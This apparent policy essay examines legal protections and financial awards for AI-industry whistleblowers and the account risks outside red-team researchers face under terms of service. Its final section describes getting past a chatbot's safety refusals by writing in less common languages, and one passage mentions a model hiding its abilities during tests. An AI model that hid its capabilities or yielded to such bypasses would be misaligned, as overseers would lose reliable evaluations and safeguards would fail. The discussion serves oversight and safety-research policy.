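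That last condition fits AI badly. Suppose a covered employee tells California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk and has to describe the model's design to explain it. SB 53 bars the company from retaliating. But if the risk involves no violation of law, the federal immunity does not clearly apply, and the company might still sue the employee for disclosing a trade secret. A judge might well dismiss a lawsuit over a report that state law expressly protects, but the employee can't count on that.

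Section 1102.5 does not restrict how employers treat employees who breach trade secret confidentiality, an exception that SB 53's own section does not contain. An employee who wants to reveal a trade secret would therefore be wise to see a lawyer first. The immunity also covers telling the lawyer, provided that the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

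New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, relies on the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees. San Francisco Public Press reports that this law covers people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that it also covers contractors and that a serious danger to one person is enough to qualify.

Illinois has a similar general law, which protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. This law covers AI employees regardless of what the state's frontier AI law adds. California, where most of the relevant people work, therefore protects reports of lawful conduct only when the danger is much larger than either of these states requires.

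The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group of people, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and relatives who might suffer at work because of someone else's report. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act, with protection due to begin in August 2026. People can report inside their organisation or go straight to the authorities. The EU's AI Office also has a dedicated reporting channel, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helped to design.

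Under the directive, an employee only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it had another, justified reason for its actions. But the report must concern conduct that breaks EU rules or defeats their purpose, so a report about a danger that the AI Act does not cover may not qualify. The directive also leaves the amount of compensation to national law. A researcher in San Francisco who reported a breach to EU authorities would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

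### The federal proposal

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would create one for AI. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company with the authority to act.

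Under the bill, a dismissed employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration first. An agreement like OpenAI's of 2024 could not have stopped a former employee from taking a protected report to Congress.

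Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to strengthen it. Their best criticism is that its wording about failing to respond appropriately would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic response. Federal employees have long had protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger without having to prove that it was handled badly.

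Gitau and colleagues also worry about equity, because the bill doubles "back pay" without defining it. Suppose an employee earns a salary of $400,000 and holds a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. The company dismisses them after 18 months, and they win their case 18 months later without having found other work. By then they have lost $600,000 in salary and $1.5 million in equity that would have vested. If back pay means salary alone, they receive $1.2 million. If it includes the equity, they receive $4.2 million. Gitau and colleagues think courts might well allow some recovery for equity, but they call the case law unsettled and want the bill to include equity by name.

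Their other proposals include a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, a 90-day presumption of retaliation, temporary court orders, and permission for a worker to stay in the country while a claim is pending. A 1 percent fine would hurt even a very large company, as intended, but it would also give the industry a strong reason to fight a bill that has so far met little opposition.

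In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That August, Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also found whistleblower protections in a separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. All of these were still proposals then.

| Law | Who can use it | Dangers that break no law | Telling the public |
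|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the most serious risks | Catastrophic risks only | No |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers | No |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and others | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, under conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, if the company responded badly | No |

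### Telling the press or a safety organisation

None of the American laws in the table protects an AI company employee who takes confidential information to a journalist or a private safety organisation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who commented on OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, thinks this is probably right. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, call the Grassley bill's limits sensible, because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. LawAI's guide to designing such laws adds that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model by hiring one employee with access to it, and that a public account of a dangerous capability might help someone reproduce it.

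Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who goes public, but only in three situations: the employee has already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, the employee reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believes that using the official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information. The EU directive sets similar conditions.

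They say that protecting whistleblowers who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have some protection of this kind. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights. The government dismissed him in 2006, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015. Extending such protection to employees of private companies, whose secrets have commercial value, would be new.

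LawAI's own analysis of SB 53 provides the strongest support for Gitau and colleagues' position. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, lacks clear power to make a company change anything, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An employee could follow every rule and still end up warning an official who can't act. LawAI proposes giving a capable government office the job of receiving these reports. If such an office existed and acted quickly, far fewer employees would have good reason to go public. Until then, the official route that Bullock and Arnold prefer exists only in part.

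The proposal's exception for futility is a weakness. Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40 percent of the whistleblower cases that Beri and Baker studied. If so many people expect official channels to fail, using the exception to skip them could become the norm. A court would have to decide whose doubts were reasonable, and employees would learn the answer only after speaking out.

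The objection about secrets is strong when the disclosure is to a newspaper, but weaker when it is to an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement and already works with the company. A narrower law could protect confidential disclosures to approved evaluators but not disclosures to the press. Someone would have to approve the evaluators, and companies might respond to the law by giving them less access.

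The OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring had no effect might have qualified under Gitau and colleagues' first condition if they had waited a reasonable time and then gone public. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would have found it harder to qualify, because they do not claim that they went to outsiders after official channels failed.

Outside evaluators also have little protection. They may see that a developer has reported only its best test results, but they are not the developer's employees or contractors. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This seems easier to justify than a general right to go public, because evaluators could still report only to the recipients the law allows.

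### How often claims succeed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, is the best guide to how an AI whistleblower law might work. It uses the same two-stage test as the Grassley bill and the same 180-day route into federal court. Employees rarely won in the act's first three years, though lawmakers had expected it to favour them. Richard Moberly, a law professor who studied that period, reported in 2007 that only 3.6 percent won in the initial investigation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and only 6.5 percent won on appeal to an administrative judge. He blamed decision-makers who read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it.

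Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, eight years after it passed the law. Employees of AI companies could face a similar wait while courts decide who counts as a covered employee in California or what an appropriate response is under the federal bill.

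Later figures are no better. The table totals OSHA's published decisions under each statute for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, including those under the aviation safety law, whose procedure the Grassley bill would borrow. It also includes the California decisions that CalMatters obtained.

| Claims | Decisions | Employee won | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–23 | 803 | 9 (1.1%) | 156 (19.4%) |
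| Aviation safety, 2018–23 | 484 | 13 (2.7%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| California, all retaliation claims, 2021 | 237 | 9 (3.8%) | Not counted |

The few formal victories are a poor measure of how many claims had merit, because employers have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose. About one in five Sarbanes-Oxley claimants got something through a win or a settlement, although OSHA's figures do not include the amounts. Another 89 cases, or 11 percent, moved to federal court, and the figures exclude their outcomes there.

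OSHA dismissed 58 percent of the Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Some were surely weak, but OSHA's investigations have sometimes been poor. *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*, in *Safety+Health* magazine, describes an official audit of cases from the year to October 2009. The audit found that about 80 percent of the investigations fell short on at least one of eight essential elements. The totals don't show how many employees lost because of a poor investigation rather than a weak case.

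OSHA's full-time whistleblower staff has since fallen from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers. Complaints rose over the same period, and new cases per employee went from about 22 to about 29. The administration has proposed moving 38 of those staff to a new office, which would handle every retaliation law except the one on workplace safety. If Congress passed the Grassley bill, AI cases would presumably go to that office.

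California has a longer queue. By April 2023, its Labor Commissioner had 4,878 retaliation claims awaiting investigation. Workers filed an average of 706 claims a month in 2022, so the 237 decisions made in 2021 would cover only about ten days of new claims. One lawyer said the state was then hearing cases from five years earlier, and that a client of hers had disappeared by the time officials replied. The legislature has since funded more positions, though the office's employees complained of slow hiring and persistent vacancies. The latest retaliation report on the state's list covers 2021, so it is hard to tell whether the money has helped. An AI employee could avoid the queue by suing in court, but would pay more in legal fees.

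These odds do little to change the decision of the hypothetical employee who faces a 60 percent chance of retaliation, a $2 million loss if it occurs and $100,000 in other costs. If one dismissed employee in five recovered the whole loss, which is a generous assumption, the average loss when retaliation occurs would fall from $2 million to $1.6 million. The expected cost of speaking out would then fall from $1.3 million to $1.06 million, still about twice the $0.5 million that speaking out is worth to this person.

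Low success rates do not prove that the laws fail, because the figures leave out employers that decided against retaliating after a lawyer warned them about the law. They also don't measure how many people spoke up because the law existed. The nearest evidence is discouraging. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,000 workers in California, which has some of the strictest labour laws in the country. Some 38 percent said that they had experienced a workplace violation, but only 10 percent had reported one to a state agency, and many said that fear of retaliation would stop them. The survey had no comparison group in a state with weaker laws, so it can't show what California's laws achieved. It does show that even under strict laws, most people with something to report may not go to a state agency.

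### Help that does not depend on winning

Support organisations can help before a dispute starts, when an employee most needs to know whether a worry is sound and what the law allows. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an insider anonymously question independent experts, whom AIWI and the insider choose together. The insider asks without revealing confidential information, so an expert might explain, for example, whether a certain test result would be alarming in general. Withholding confidential information protects the employee but limits the answer, because the worrying detail is often confidential.

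AIWI also connects insiders with lawyers and financial advisers, many of whom work for free, and offers defence grants for legal costs. The Signals Network, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers in technology cases. Employees can get this kind of help without first proving retaliation to a judge. But an organisation that can pay for a lawyer can't necessarily replace two years of salary, let alone $2 million in equity.

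Gitau and colleagues describe AIWI's services but do not report how many people have used them, how large the grants are or how many requests AIWI turned down. Some details must stay secret, because a published count of one user at a small company could identify that person. Yearly totals across all companies would be much less risky and would help donors judge whether lack of money is what keeps insiders quiet.

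Companies can help at almost no cost by publishing their whistleblowing policies, as AIWI has asked. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish the internal rules for handling a report. An employee who has to ask the personnel department for the policy may reveal that they are thinking of using it. If the policy is public, employees can read it at home and show it to a lawyer, and people with job offers can compare it with a rival's. Outsiders can also hold the company to it later. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, a dated public text would at least establish what the rules were.

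## Paying whistleblowers

A successful retaliation claim gives an employee back some of what they lost. Two American programmes go further and offer rewards, and both have made a few whistleblowers rich. Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers are usually based on one of the two.

### How the SEC pays for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has offered awards to whistleblowers since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower must come forward before the SEC asks them about the subject, and must offer original information drawn from their own knowledge or analysis. That information must lead to an enforcement action that ends in sanctions of more than $1 million.

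Someone who meets these conditions gets between 10 and 30 percent of the money the SEC collects. The SEC normally pays the full 30 percent if that is $5 million or less and the person has done nothing wrong. In bigger cases it weighs how much the information mattered and how much the whistleblower helped, and it pays less to people who joined in the misconduct or waited too long to report. The awards come from a fund of money collected from lawbreakers through sanctions, not from taxpayers.

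Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, gives the example of Merrill Lynch, a brokerage that used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' funds for its own trading. Insiders reported it, and in 2016 the firm paid $415 million to settle. Two years later, three anonymous whistleblowers shared $83 million, or 20 percent of the settlement.

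SEC whistleblower awards are rare. In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from just two people. It awarded a little over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. Excluding the two prolific tipsters, that is roughly one award for every 300 tips, or about $4,000 per tip. These ratios are crude because awards mostly relate to tips from earlier years. An insider with documents has far better odds of an award than the average tipster.

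The SEC's total whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) reports a fall from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports a rise to more than $158 million, for 65 people, in fiscal 2026. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become stingier.

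Whistleblowers also wait a long time to be paid. The SEC has to investigate before there is any money to share, and Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program* puts the median time from opening a case to filing it at 21.6 months in fiscal 2020. Complex financial fraud cases averaged 34 months. The decision on the award begins only after that. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reports an official audit's finding that this last step took more than a year on average, down from nearly four years before late 2019. A whistleblower who lost their job on the day of the tip could easily wait three or four years for any award money.

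Some whistleblowers provide valuable help and still receive no award. In one 2025 case, the whistleblower identified key witnesses and saved SEC staff a great deal of time, but the agency paid no award because it had collected no money from the wrongdoers. Financial Advisor's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Despite Record Surge in Tips* describes two men who reported a company that later went bankrupt. A bankruptcy court returned about $1 billion to investors, but the SEC ruled that the men had no claim to any of it, and they appealed.

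### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act covers fraud against the US government, such as billing for medical care that nobody received. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower typically gets 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, with larger shares in cases the government didn't take over.

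Congress made these suits much more attractive in 1986, in a reform led by Chuck Grassley, the senator behind the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* show 31 new whistleblower suits in fiscal 1987. The department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record 1,297 in fiscal 2025. Settlements and judgments in whistleblower suits came to more than $5.3 billion that year.

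Whistleblowers received about $330 million, or 6 percent of the headline total, according to Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025*. That is well short of 15 percent, probably in part because the total includes money defendants have not yet paid. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* cites a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen that was still on appeal.

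The act also faces constitutional challenges. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that letting private people sue on the government's behalf was unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out that ruling on 1 September 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the court sent two other constitutional arguments back to the judge. Anyone drafting an AI law on this model would have to allow for the chance that one of those arguments succeeds.

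### Nothing to share

Both programmes pay awards from money the government takes from lawbreakers. If an AI company does something dangerous but legal, nobody fines it, so there is no money from which to pay a whistleblower 30 percent. An employee who reports the danger has no award to apply for, even though the information may be more valuable to the public than the Merrill Lynch tip was.

The existing programmes do cover AI companies that commit ordinary fraud. If a company lied to investors about its safety tests, a tip to the SEC might earn an award. If it sold a model to a government agency and knowingly broke the cybersecurity rules in the contract, an employee might sue under the False Claims Act, since the Justice Department already pursues contractors for this. But the award depends on the size of the fraud, not the danger of the product, so an employee who reports a dangerous product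 may get nothing if the company was honest about it.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements, which they said made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards.

Laws written for AI could supply the missing fines, but so far the fines are small. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation and gives whistleblowers no share. A single fine of that size would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million.

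Disclosure costs the invented employee from the start of the report $1.3 million on average, and speaking out is worth $0.5 million to them before any award. The table uses a 20 percent share and a 10 percent chance of getting it.

| Fine | Award | Value at a 10 percent chance | Total gain G | Cost C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | $20,000 | $0.52 million | $1.3 million |
| $10 million | $2 million | $200,000 | $0.7 million | $1.3 million |
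| $40 million | $8 million | $800,000 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| $200 million | $40 million | $4 million | $4.5 million | $1.3 million |

With a $10 million fine, the award adds $200,000 to the employee's gain, and the employee stays silent. The fine has to exceed $40 million before the award persuades the employee to report. The government could instead offer the smaller award and protect employees better. Halving the chance of retaliation lowers the employee's expected cost of reporting to $700,000, which equals the gain from a $10 million fine, so a little legal aid would then be enough to make reporting worthwhile.

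The table overstates the value of awards because it doesn't discount money that arrives years later. An employee who discounts the future at 10 percent a year would value $200,000 received in four years at about $137,000 today, and someone with a mortgage and no salary might value it at less.

A worse mismatch is that a programme that pays whistleblowers a share of fines pays least for the reports that are most useful for AI safety. Fines tend to be largest after a disaster, when the damage is plain and a regulator is under pressure to act. The most useful reports come before anything has gone wrong, when the fine might be trivial or there might be none.

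### Awards for reporting chip smuggling

The American model fits advanced AI chips quite well. The United States bans their export to China, and smugglers have plenty of reason to ignore the ban. In early 2025, Singapore's authorities arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had only one officer to investigate violations across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald wrote in June 2025.

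Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any penalty that resulted from their report, along with confidentiality and protection from retaliation. A new fund, financed by penalties, would pay for the awards and the staff to process tips.

BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a report of a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million penalty. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the award alone is three times the cost of disclosure. Grunewald estimates that an insider at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could have earned more than $150 million by reporting that the company was making chips for Huawei. Instead, an outside research firm discovered this by examining a Huawei chip, after TSMC had shipped millions of chips.

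The main difficulty is collecting the money, because many smugglers are small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia, with no American presence and too little cash to pay a penalty on that scale. Grunewald admits that potential whistleblowers will have little reason to report them. The bill should work better against large companies with American assets. Its starting fund would also be modest. Median annual penalties since 1996 are about $13 million, and 20 percent of that is $2.6 million.

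The bill covers only one kind of AI danger, and only indirectly. It would not help an employee who is worried about a model's behaviour.

### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a broader system, in which a single office would receive and investigate tips about breaches of AI rules. It would pay whistleblowers a share of sanctions, as the SEC does, but probably a higher one, because AI researchers may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. They draw on a model by the economist Yehonatan Givati, in which the best award rises with both the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and the whistleblower's personal losses from reporting it.

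The sanctions would have to be big enough to cancel out what a company expected to gain from breaking the rules. Gitau and colleagues, for example, suggest fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for violations of a whistleblower law, which is up to $200 million for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A 20 percent share of sanctions that large would be ample for almost anyone.

Besides paying whistleblowers, the plan would let them send tips anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and an advice service would help them judge whether they had seen a real violation. The office could also offer S visas, which the United States gives to informants, to foreigners who report breaches abroad. Beri and Baker emphasize staffing because leaving true tips unread lowers the chance of an award, which discourages other people from reporting. They note that critics consider the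 SEC badly understaffed, with 30 to 50 people to handle tens of thousands of tips a year.

Beri and Baker suggest that people who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, should perhaps not be equally eligible for payment. That makes sense in accounting, but at an AI company the staff whose job is to look for dangers are often the only ones who know about them. An exclusion written too broadly would leave out the people the office most needs to hear from.

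The office also can't pay for reports of dangers that no rule covers. Beri and Baker designed the office to make AI regulation work better, so it depends on regulation worth enforcing. They also warn that introducing a very generous programme all at once might make companies more resistant to audits and other rules, so in some cases they would prefer to extend it gradually.

### Bounties backed by insurance

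The economist Robin Hanson has argued for enforcing criminal law through what he calls fine-insured bounties. In a rough version for AI, the law would set a large fine for a particular breach, such as skipping a required test. A developer would have to buy insurance that covers the fine before training a model. Anyone who proved a breach would collect the fine from the insurer as a bounty.

If an insurer covers the developer's fines, a whistleblower who helps win a case can be paid even when the company has no money left. The insurer also has the expertise to watch the developer. Because it expects to pay for skipped tests, it will want to inspect the testing and will charge a careless developer more. The fine can be for the skipped test itself, so it can be imposed before any disaster happens.

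Someone still has to write down in advance what counts as a breach, which is difficult for dangers that nobody has seen yet. Insurance could also let people profit from staged breaches. Normally, a developer and a whistleblower who stage a breach together lose money, because the penalty is larger than the award. If an insurer pays the penalty, they can split the award. The insurer could guard against this with a large deductible or by refusing to pay for staged breaches, but it would then have to prove that a breach was staged, and honest whistleblowers might wait years while it tried.

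### Private money

Donors can pay whistleblowers even when no law was broken and no fine was collected. After OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024, people sympathetic to Daniel Kokotajlo suggested several ways donors could help the next person in his position. The suggestions included replacing half of whatever a whistleblower gave up, awarding an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 to someone who had suffered personally for acting with integrity, and covering the legal costs and damages of people who break non-disclosure agreements to reveal a danger.

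Replacing half the loss would not quite persuade the hypothetical employee to speak. Replacing all of it would, because only the $100,000 of effort and legal expenses would remain. A $100,000 prize would add little financial incentive, since even a one in ten chance of winning it is worth only $10,000. The prize's value would be mostly in the honour, which raises m in the model, and a donor could provide much of that honour for less money.

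If donors decide whom to help only after a disclosure, employees can't count on that help when deciding whether to disclose. If donors promise money beforehand, some people may hold back information until someone agrees to pay for it, and donors have to set a price without knowing what the information is. One proposal is to let a few trusted experts hear an outline first and advise on whether it is worth funding, but even the outline may breach the employee's confidentiality agreement.

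Donors also take a legal risk, because someone who offers an employee money to break a contract can be sued for inducing the breach. A large AI company would have the motive and the lawyers to sue. Paying legal bills for a person who has already decided to speak is much safer, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's defence grants already do something similar. This helps with k, but for a well-paid employee most of the cost is in L.

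### Do payments bring more reports?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) provides the best-known evidence. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can therefore often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

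The authors take this large gap as a sign that money matters. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and its fraud may simply be easier for a nurse or a billing clerk to see. The study also covers only frauds that somebody caught. It is good evidence that employees are an important source, and suggestive evidence that awards make them a better one. It also shows that many employees suffered for reporting, since 82 percent of those whose names came out said they had been forced out or had seen their duties change significantly.

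*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It compares whistleblowers whose financial incentives under the False Claims Act differed, partly because of how courts interpreted the law. People filed more suits where the incentives were stronger. Because the comparison stays within one law, it doesn't have to assume that hospitals and banks are alike.

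Neither study shows whether compensation would work as well as a reward. The closest test is *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021). American states raise unemployment benefits at different times, and each increase makes being dismissed slightly less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared these increases with the number of safety complaints employees filed with OSHA against their workplaces. Employees filed more complaints when benefits increased.

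This result is important because unemployment benefit doesn't pay for information. People who lose their jobs get it whether or not they complained about anything, so it gives no one a motive to exaggerate. They also don't have to prove retaliation. The effect seems to come purely from making dismissal less frightening.

It is unclear how far this carries over to AI companies. California pays at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits, usually for up to 26 weeks. The total of $11,700 is well under 1 percent of the hypothetical employee's $2 million loss. A change in benefits that influences a warehouse worker might not influence an AI researcher, and nobody has tested compensation large enough to influence the researcher.

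### Better reports and less misconduct

More reports help only if the extra ones have merit. In the False Claims Act study, they seem to have had merit. With stronger incentives, the government joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If money had mainly attracted opportunists, both shares should have fallen. Investigations also took longer, which could mean that the cases were more serious or just that officials had more of them to handle.

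It is harder to tell whether payment reduces misconduct, because nobody can count the frauds that never came to light. Penalty totals don't help answer the question. Grunewald infers from $2.2 billion in awards that whistleblowers have helped the SEC impose between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties, but the agency might have found some of those violations without them.

A few studies have tried to measure deterrence directly. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies that became newly exposed to paid whistleblowing in 2010 with companies that state laws had already exposed to it. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely in the first group relative to the second. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by Jetson Leder-Luis, looked at Medicare, the American health programme for older people.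 Whistleblower suits that had settled for $1.9 billion were followed by about $18.9 billion in avoided spending over five years. That figure reflects the lawsuits as a whole, including the government's enforcement, so the savings can't all be attributed to the awards.

In AI, it is doubtful that the office receiving a tip could verify it. An inspector can check whether a machine has a safety guard, and an accountant can check whether reported revenue was real. But if an employee reports that a model hides its abilities during tests, the office needs people who can tell whether that is true. Without them, larger rewards would mostly bring more reports that the office couldn't check.

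### False reports

People often fear that awards will attract liars and cranks. The fear seems to have some basis, since two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips in one year and about 12,000 the next. But the SEC requires people who want an award to declare under oath that their information is true, and it can ban those who keep making frivolous claims. It banned five people in fiscal 2025.

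Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. A false tip that is rejected only takes up some staff time. But if false tips regularly led to fines, companies would expect to be fined whether or not they obeyed the rules, and would have less reason to obey. This is right about fines, but an investigation alone can also hurt a company, particularly one about to raise money. A competent office should keep the investigation confidential until it has findings to present.

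Somebody might also cause a violation in order to report it, though Grunewald knows of no example in existing programmes. Such a scheme would generally lose money, because two conspirators who earned a $3 million award would first have to pay a $10 million penalty. An employee could still profit by tricking the employer into a breach, but an employer that easy to trick probably has a problem worth knowing about.

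### Waiting for a bigger award

A whistleblower who is paid a share of the fine might earn more by waiting, because the fine often grows as the misconduct continues. The SEC responds by cutting awards for delay, as it did in eight cases in fiscal 2025. Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog* describes an award of about $3.5 million in July 2026, which the SEC set after criticising the whistleblower for waiting at least 27 months. For about a year of that time, the whistleblower already knew about the SEC's award programme and had a lawyer.

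Competition also discourages waiting, because only original information earns an award and a colleague might report it first. This works better when many people know about the problem than when only two researchers do and they are friends. A delay of 27 months would be far more serious in AI, where a company might release several generations of models in the meantime. Paying a fixed sum for early warnings would remove the incentive to wait, but someone would have to decide what each warning was worth.

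### Going over the company's head

Companies complain that awards tempt employees to go straight to a regulator with problems a manager would have fixed quickly. The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting through its awards. It can pay more to someone who told the company first, and that person can still receive an award if the company then reports itself. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced no awards for whistleblower interference with internal reporting systems.

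However, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only the boss has to rely on other laws. Someone who knows the rules well will therefore want to tell the SEC early, even if reporting internally first could increase the award. An AI law could avoid this by protecting internal and external reports equally.

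### Payment and conscience

Most whistleblowers act at least partly for moral reasons, and psychologists have long suspected that paying people for a good deed can make them less willing to do it. In the model, an award would raise qa, the expected payment, but lower m, the dollar value of the employee's moral motive. An expected award of $200,000 would make the employee less willing to report if it lowered m, which starts at $0.5 million, by more than $200,000, or 40 percent.

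*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used a laboratory experiment to test how rewards and public judgement affect whistleblowing. Participants could report lawbreaking that benefited the wrongdoer and harmed the public. Some could earn a reward for reporting, and some knew that other people would judge what they did. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken moral and social motives. The prospect of judgement encouraged reporting when the public could see the harm and discouraged it when the public couldn't.

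That second finding may matter more for AI than the first. Outsiders often can't see the harm from an untested model, so the public may not understand why an AI whistleblower is concerned.

Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards increase reporting in experiments but that the results conflict on whether rewards crowd out moral motives. The stakes in the laboratory are also much lower than for a researcher who gives up a career and most of their friends, since a student who reports a stranger gives up only a few dollars.

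Even if an award doesn't change a whistleblower's motives, it can change how others see them. A company can tell reporters that its critic is motivated by money, and colleagues may believe it. Compensation should be less open to this charge because it only replaces what the person lost, but Butler and colleagues did not test this.

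## Legal and account risks for outside researchers who report flaws

Whistleblower laws mostly don't cover outside researchers who test AI models. These researchers usually need an account with the company, and they must accept its terms of service to open one.

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a chatbot refuses to explain methods of self-harm in English but will explain them in Zulu. The suspicion is reasonable because other researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards in 2023 by writing to it in less common languages. The researcher can only check by asking for content that the company bans.

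### Testing the model

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited tests that try to elicit harmful answers. The companies wrote those terms to deter people who want to use such answers, but they rarely made clear exceptions for people who want to report them. A company could close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. That would also stop any other research that depended on the account.

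Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. They did identify Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if people knowingly infringed copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

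Even researchers who never lose an account have to spend time keeping up with the terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that researchers or their institutions must keep checking for changes, which can force a project in a new direction. Some terms also restrict inferring people's emotions, an ordinary topic in psychology.

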